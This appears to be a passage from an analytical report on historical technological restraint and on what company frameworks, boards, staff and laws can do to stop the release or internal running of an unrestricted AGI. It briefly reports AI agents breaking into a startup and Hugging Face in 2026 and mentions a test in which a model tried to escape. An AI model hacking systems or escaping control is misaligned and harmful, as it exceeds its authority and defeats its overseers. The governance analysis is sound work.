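PGP didn't cause the disaster that some officials feared. Some criminals use strong encryption, which has made some investigations harder, but it also protects online shopping, banking and dissidents' messages. The United States greatly relaxed its export rules for encryption in 2000. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Zimmermann said he had no regrets. He had considered since the early 1990s that terrorists might use PGP, and he still thought the benefits were greater.

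He was probably right, and this should make us more careful about trusting official warnings. His case is weaker evidence that people who act alone have good judgement. If ten people each release something that has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, on average nine of them will look wise afterwards. Any single use of PGP could also do only limited damage, because a criminal who encrypts a message still has to commit a crime, and the police can still follow the money or question witnesses.

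The feared harm also didn't happen after Asilomar, where scientists had been cautious. Both decisions turned out well, so we can't judge from the outcomes alone whether caution is better. We have to compare what would have happened if each decision had been wrong. The biologists would have lost some months of research and could have resumed at any time, but Zimmermann could never have taken PGP back.

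In other cases the harm arrives slowly. Wilson's 2013 gun was crude and unreliable, so at first the alarm looked exaggerated. Other people then spent years improving on the idea, and police in several countries now regularly seize printed guns. After the killing of a health insurance executive in New York in December 2024, police said the suspect had a gun that appeared to be partly 3D-printed. Similarly, the damage from publishing an AGI's weights would depend on what people later learned to do with them.

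Nobody is publicly known to have recreated smallpox in the eight years since the horsepox paper, but this is weak evidence about the risk, because one attacker may be enough.

### Technologies that people left alone

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where people held back from a technology because of harm to others. It counts a case only if the people deciding expected to capture substantial value and wouldn't have borne the downside directly. A company that would bear only a small share of the loss is in a similar position. The group has investigated three cases in detail, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up.

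| Technology | Estimated benefit given up | What held people back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests, accidents, and bans or costly rules |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Medical ethics and the boards that enforce it |

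If these estimates are roughly right, people can resist very large temptations, but restraint can also be a mistake. Hundreds of thousands of people may have died because vaccine trials took longer than necessary.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of the restraint to social norms. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk losing its standing in medicine as well as being fined. Regulators also have a personal reason to be cautious, because they take the blame when they approve something that goes badly and get little credit when it goes well. Past disasters help maintain these norms, and people still cite the Fukushima accident when they argue against nuclear power.

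Norms can also collapse quickly. Climate scientists avoided publishing on geoengineering until 2006, when the editor of a major journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

The main weakness in all three cases, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it's unclear who would have benefited. Cooling the planet might be worth trillions to the world without making any one company rich. A vaccine maker wouldn't have gained much from saving lives a month sooner if it could sell every dose anyway. So these cases are good evidence that people can leave a large public benefit unused, but much weaker evidence that they would turn down a large profit for themselves.

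### What the historical record leaves out

What people remember and record distorts any list of cases like these. Historians write books about the terrible weapons that countries build, but a proposal that officials read and reject may leave only a memo, and sometimes leaves no record at all.

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, makes this argument in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Countries started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a bomb. Edward Teller proposed a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but the United States never built it. Maas adds that people often misread such cases afterwards, assuming that the abandoned technology could never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it. In a comment on a related discussion, he said his survey had about 160 possible cases of delay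 or restraint, though many needed more research.

Some of the 160 cases Maas lists probably aren't examples of restraint. One is the electric car, which lost ground in the early 20th century partly because Americans saw petrol cars as more masculine. But poor batteries may have mattered more, and dropping a product because it doesn't work well isn't evidence of restraint.

People can also fake restraint. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran a huge programme to develop them. Before defectors exposed the programme in 1989, a historian could have counted the treaty as a success for arms control. A company could similarly promise not to run an unrestricted AGI internally, then secretly run one.

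The historical record also has a gap for the worst outcomes, because it includes only the gambles with human extinction that people survived. If the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have been left to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this leads us to systematically underestimate such risks.

Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Imagine two worlds in which people take the same ten gambles. Each gamble has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the safe world and a 50% chance in the dangerous one. People have a 90% chance of surviving all ten in the safe world and a 0.1% chance in the dangerous one. If we initially thought the two worlds equally likely, surviving all ten gambles should make us about 99.9% sure that we live in the safe one. Survival counts as evidence because it is much more likely in the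 safe world, even though we could never have observed our own extinction.

Thomas accepts the original argument's claim that surviving worlds have usually been lucky, and that their records therefore show fewer potentially fatal events than the true rate implies. But long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out.

Thomas's reasoning seems sound, but it isn't very reassuring about new technologies, because we have so few gambles to learn from. Even if each gamble had a 26% chance of killing everyone, people would still have a 5% chance of surviving ten in a row. We therefore learn very little from surviving Trinity alone. We can be confident that the test was safe mainly because physicists later understood the reactions much better, and an AGI would involve different dangers.

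### How well these cases fit AGI

PGP and the printable gun are the closest matches to publishing an AGI's weights, because people could copy both almost for free and the authorities acted too late. Nuclear weapons are quite different because a government that wants a bomb still needs rare materials and large plants that inspectors can look for. At its peak, the US bomb project employed about one in every 1,000 Americans, and it spent most of its budget on separating uranium. Training an AGI may also take enormous facilities, but anyone who downloads its weights can skip the training.

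Private profit makes AGI harder to resist than most of these technologies. Nobody expected to make much money from mirror bacteria, and biologists agreed to their 1974 pause before the first big genetic engineering company existed. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way. AI companies can sell each improved model, so they can make money before they build an AGI. AI Impacts expects them to capture more of the value they create than a nuclear power company or a geoengineering project could.

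People disagreed about the risk in most of the eight cases, as they do about AGI, but some of those disagreements were easier to settle. Physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and the biologists who knew most about mirror cells came to agree by studying the evidence. Nobody can do a similar calculation for an AGI. A strong norm against releasing one would be hard to build while some respected researchers think the danger is close to zero.

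Accidents may not build that norm in time either. Public opinion turned against nuclear power after accidents that the world survived. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, but AI Impacts points out that a single AI system might endanger everyone. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 could serve as an early warning, but people can see many small accidents with a technology and still not know how bad the worst one would be.

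A company that runs an AGI internally would be in much the same position as the scientists at Trinity. A small group would decide in secret, rely on its own safety checks and put everyone at risk. Fermi and Rabi thought a pledge against the hydrogen bomb could work even without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test. A data centre running an AGI might look like any other, so a similar pledge by AI companies would need inspectors inside the buildings.

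## What holds an organisation back, and what makes it give way?

AI companies don't yet have outside inspectors in their data centres, so the people best placed to stop a company from running or releasing an unrestricted AGI are its own staff, managers and directors. An organisation can be far more careful than its members if several of them have to approve a launch. If five people each have a 16% chance of wrongly approving a harmful release, and any one of them can launch it alone, the chance that it goes ahead is 58%. If all five have to agree, the chance is about one in 10,000.

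The one in 10,000 figure holds only if all five people judge independently. If the other four defer to the chief executive, the chance rises back to 16%. People often do defer at work. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. NASA managers objected, and a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol withdrew its advice, and all seven astronauts died in the launch the next morning.

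People are also less likely to act when they think others could. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Among those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each independently had a 31% chance of acting, someone would still get help about 84% of the time. The same five people would be less likely to stop a launch, because one objector is rarely enough.

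Companies do have more to lose than someone with an anonymous account, and liability can make them add safeguards. But Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots only in late 2025, after families had sued it over the deaths of teenagers who used them.

AI companies have generally been more careful than the individuals who publish altered models within hours, but less careful than many of their own employees would like.

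### What the safety frameworks block

At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025, and the number more than doubled that year, according to Bengio and colleagues.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may deploy a model that reaches High in an area such as hacking or biology only if it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development. An internal committee assesses the safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

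Anthropic no longer has a fixed list of safeguards that must be in place for it to continue. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead.

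Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, requires a case for safety before the company releases a model that has reached a "critical capability level".

| Framework | What blocks a release | Who can let it go ahead | What changes if a rival is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High danger without sufficient safeguards | Leadership, though the board can reverse its decision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on certain conditions |
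| Anthropic, July 2026 | A judgement that the benefits don't justify the risks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic's firmest promises to delay no longer apply |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A critical capability without an adequate case for safety | An internal governance body | Google may not adopt some of the protections |

The people who decide whether safeguards are "sufficient" or "adequate" work for the company that wants to sell the model. The main exception is Anthropic, whose board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk other companies are already creating.

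The frameworks have changed how companies release models. Bengio and colleagues describe how, in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released new models but added stronger protections because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

Internal deployment is harder to control, because the person who wants to misuse an AGI might run the company. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, every frontier developer have controls that restrict its employees, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic itself promises to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and use AI to check them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It treats the wider recommendation as a goal that it can't promise to meet alone.

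### How the clauses about rivals changed

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety requirements. It added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. The policy allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

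Anthropic weakened this position in October 2024. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the new version, quotes a footnote in which Anthropic wrote that if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. It kept the footnote in its May 2025 version.

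Google DeepMind added a similar condition in February 2025, warning that it might not adopt the framework unless other organisations took similar measures.

OpenAI followed in April 2025. Until then, it had ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk after safeguards. Its new framework allowed it to release more dangerous models with sufficient protections, and to lower those protections if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections. Fortune (2025) reported that critics including Max Tegmark objected.

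OpenAI attached conditions to the clause. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly admit that it is lowering its own requirements, and judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

But that last condition could be very easy to meet. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse, and a rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could weaken its own until they stopped only 30% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk would then be the main limit, and it is weakest when a rival has already made the world more dangerous. OpenAI's committee also considers other companies' deployments in its ordinary decisions, so a careless rival could influence a release even if OpenAI never invoked the clause.

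In February 2026, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer). The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

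The new policy firmly commits Anthropic to delay in two cases, both limited to models able to automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it would delay until it had a strong case that the danger was contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic would have to match them.

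Neither promise would apply if one close rival were careless, which is when a promise would be most useful. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in that case. It would also seldom have clear evidence that nobody else was close, because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier.

Some critics concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another review by Mowshowitz, reports that some outsiders now regard the labs' safety commitments as worthless. This goes too far, since a promise can change a company's behaviour for years before the company drops it. The old promise was also flawed because, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold. A company may be more honest about a danger if admitting it doesn't force the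 company to stop.

Anthropic had also narrowed its requirements in less noticeable ways. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied a stricter security standard to a model, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against theft by employees who could get access to the systems that process model weights. It argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk significantly. That may have been right for the threats it had in mind, which involved large numbers of people misusing a model, but it would be a bad assumption for an AGI that one thief could publish.

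### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's rules came under pressure on August 7, 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking skills in Astra, an unreleased model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment.

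OpenAI also paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, was still on hold on August 18, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported. Amelia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, said the affected work would stay paused for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

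In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company said the pause hurt it competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

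OpenAI's pauses are fairly good evidence that a company can stop valuable work for safety while its rivals continue. But they began after one of its agents broke into Hugging Face, so they don't show that OpenAI would stop for a danger seen only in tests. It also launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the same month as one of the pauses. And we mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how much it lost by pausing.

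OpenAI was also rewriting its framework while applying it. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but by the time it announced the rewrite, it could no longer rule out that one had.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

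OpenAI's safety staff now report to Glaese, who also has research responsibilities. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reported that their previous head, Johannes Heidecke, left after the launch of GPT-5.6. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in decisions about models and launches. That could prevent problems that a late review would only discover. But staff may also find it harder to object to a project when their own boss is responsible for its success.

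### When a board dismissed its chief executive

In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its legal duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors. On November 17, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chair, resigned the same day.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the company depended on Microsoft's money and its employees' work. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost them a lot of money. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the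 four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed. Altman was back within five days, and only one of those four directors kept a seat on the board.

A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had dismissed Sam Altman because of a breakdown in trust, and not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The dispute was partly about whether the board could oversee safety, but the board wasn't voting on a particular model, and the evidence doesn't show that it was trying to stop a dangerous AI.

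The crisis still shows that legal power gives a board little control if the staff and the main investor can rebuild the company elsewhere. A board that blocked an AGI launch could face the same threat. It might do better if it explained its reasons, which the 2023 board largely failed to do. Employees who wouldn't give up their shares over a vague complaint about candour might do so if they saw a test in which the model tried to escape.

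Boards still have a role at both leading companies. OpenAI says that a committee of its nonprofit's board may oversee safety decisions, and Anthropic's trust can request an outside review of a risk report. Neither board is publicly known to have blocked a launch that its chief executive wanted.

### What staff have changed

Staff had their clearest success at Google in 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

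Resignations at OpenAI in 2024 changed less. Jan Leike, who co-led research on controlling future AI systems, left that May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up his team. His departure is not known to have delayed any product. Each time a worried researcher leaves, the company also has one fewer person likely to object to the next launch.

Staff did win more freedom to speak. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI risks.

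One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had told The New York Times that Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine with GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from a joint safety board. The board was supposed to approve major deployments by Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. The public would probably never have known about the test without an insider.

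Anthropic's policy now lets staff report possible breaches anonymously, protects them from retaliation and allows former employees to raise safety concerns publicly. But in July 2026 the company stopped giving everyone with ordinary staff clearance the complete version of its risk reports, and promised instead to share it with at least 200 people. Sharing the reports with fewer people makes leaks less likely, including leaks that could help a thief, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice that a report is wrong.

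### Which laws can stop a release?

Most AI risk management is still voluntary, although a few places have begun to make parts of it law, as Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026. These laws mainly require companies to disclose information.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But companies don't need a licence to launch a model, and an order would come too late if the model's weights had already been published. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

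OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements such as these. The separate Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law. OpenAI can change its own extra requirements as it likes, but not the legal ones.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report serious incidents to the state. They must also give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and this requirement makes SB 53 one of the few laws that clearly apply to an AGI before its release. The law protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which a large AI company could easily afford.

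SB 53 can't stop a release. It makes a company's promises more binding while they last, but the company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

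Governments have stopped AI deployments faster with older laws than with laws written for AI. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were not available again until July 1.

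A separate US executive order that June set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly doesn't create a licence. But OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

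The June action against Anthropic is the strongest evidence so far that a government can quickly take a frontier model off the market. It worked because Anthropic still held the weights. Z.ai and DeepSeek publish their models' weights from China, where an American order has little force.

The government has also said little about how its scheme works. A company can't easily prepare for a test it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous, because they wanted it for themselves or because they disliked the company. The White House Accord of September 2026 doesn't solve this problem, because it calls for audits but gives nobody the power to block a launch.

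### A customer that wanted fewer limits

The last of these suspicions is plausible, because the same administration had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic only months earlier. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic didn't allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026, the department demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes.

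The department reasonably argued that elected governments and the courts normally decide how an army may use its weapons, and that a general can't ask a supplier for permission in the middle of a war. Dario Amodei replied that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law hadn't caught up with what AI could do in surveillance. For example, it may be legal to buy data about millions of people, and an AI could read all of it when no human staff could.

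Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and Amodei refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

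Only three days before Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic had removed its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It then accepted a serious commercial risk to keep two specific limits. A company may find it easier to defend a narrow rule that everyone can understand than a broad promise to pause. Keeping such a rule also protects its reputation with customers and staff, so Anthropic's refusal to drop the limits wasn't purely a sacrifice.

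OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that it would keep its own safeguards running. A few days later, after criticism from the public and some of its staff, it added clearer wording on surveillance. A government that can't persuade one company to remove a limit can go to another, so each company's refusal has more effect if its rivals refuse too.

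The department wanted the final say over the limits, though it did not demand an AGI without safeguards and said it had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human oversight. A government with that power over an AGI could remove the requirement for human approval, and the company that built the AGI might have no right to object or even to know.

### Which restraints have worked so far?

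| Restraint | What it has stopped or delayed | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own rules | OpenAI's training runs and some work with Astra in 2026 | A long halt while a rival sells a similar model |
| Boards and trusts | No known launch | A veto against the wishes of the chief executive, staff and investors |
| Staff protest | Google's work on Project Maven | A refusal to launch or run an AGI |
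| Lawsuits | Open-ended chats for under-18s at Character.AI | Damage greater than the company could pay for |
| EU AI Act | No known frontier release | An order to withdraw a leading model |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing directly, since it requires disclosure | Whether a bad report would embarrass a company into stopping |
| Older laws | ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, and two Anthropic models for 19 days | An order against a company that means to publish its weights |

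In the cases where we know how long a frontier model was unavailable, it was for weeks. A company can survive that without losing many customers or employees, so we can learn little from these cases about what would happen if making an AGI safe took two years. No company is publicly known to have used its clause about careless rivals. A long delay would make companies much more tempted to use those clauses, because a competitor would have time to catch up.

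The restraints look weakest for an AGI that a company runs internally for a government. The AI Act exempts purely military systems, and secrecy would prevent most employees from seeing what the AGI was doing. The government could order the company to stop, but it would also be the customer and might want the AGI to have fewer limits.
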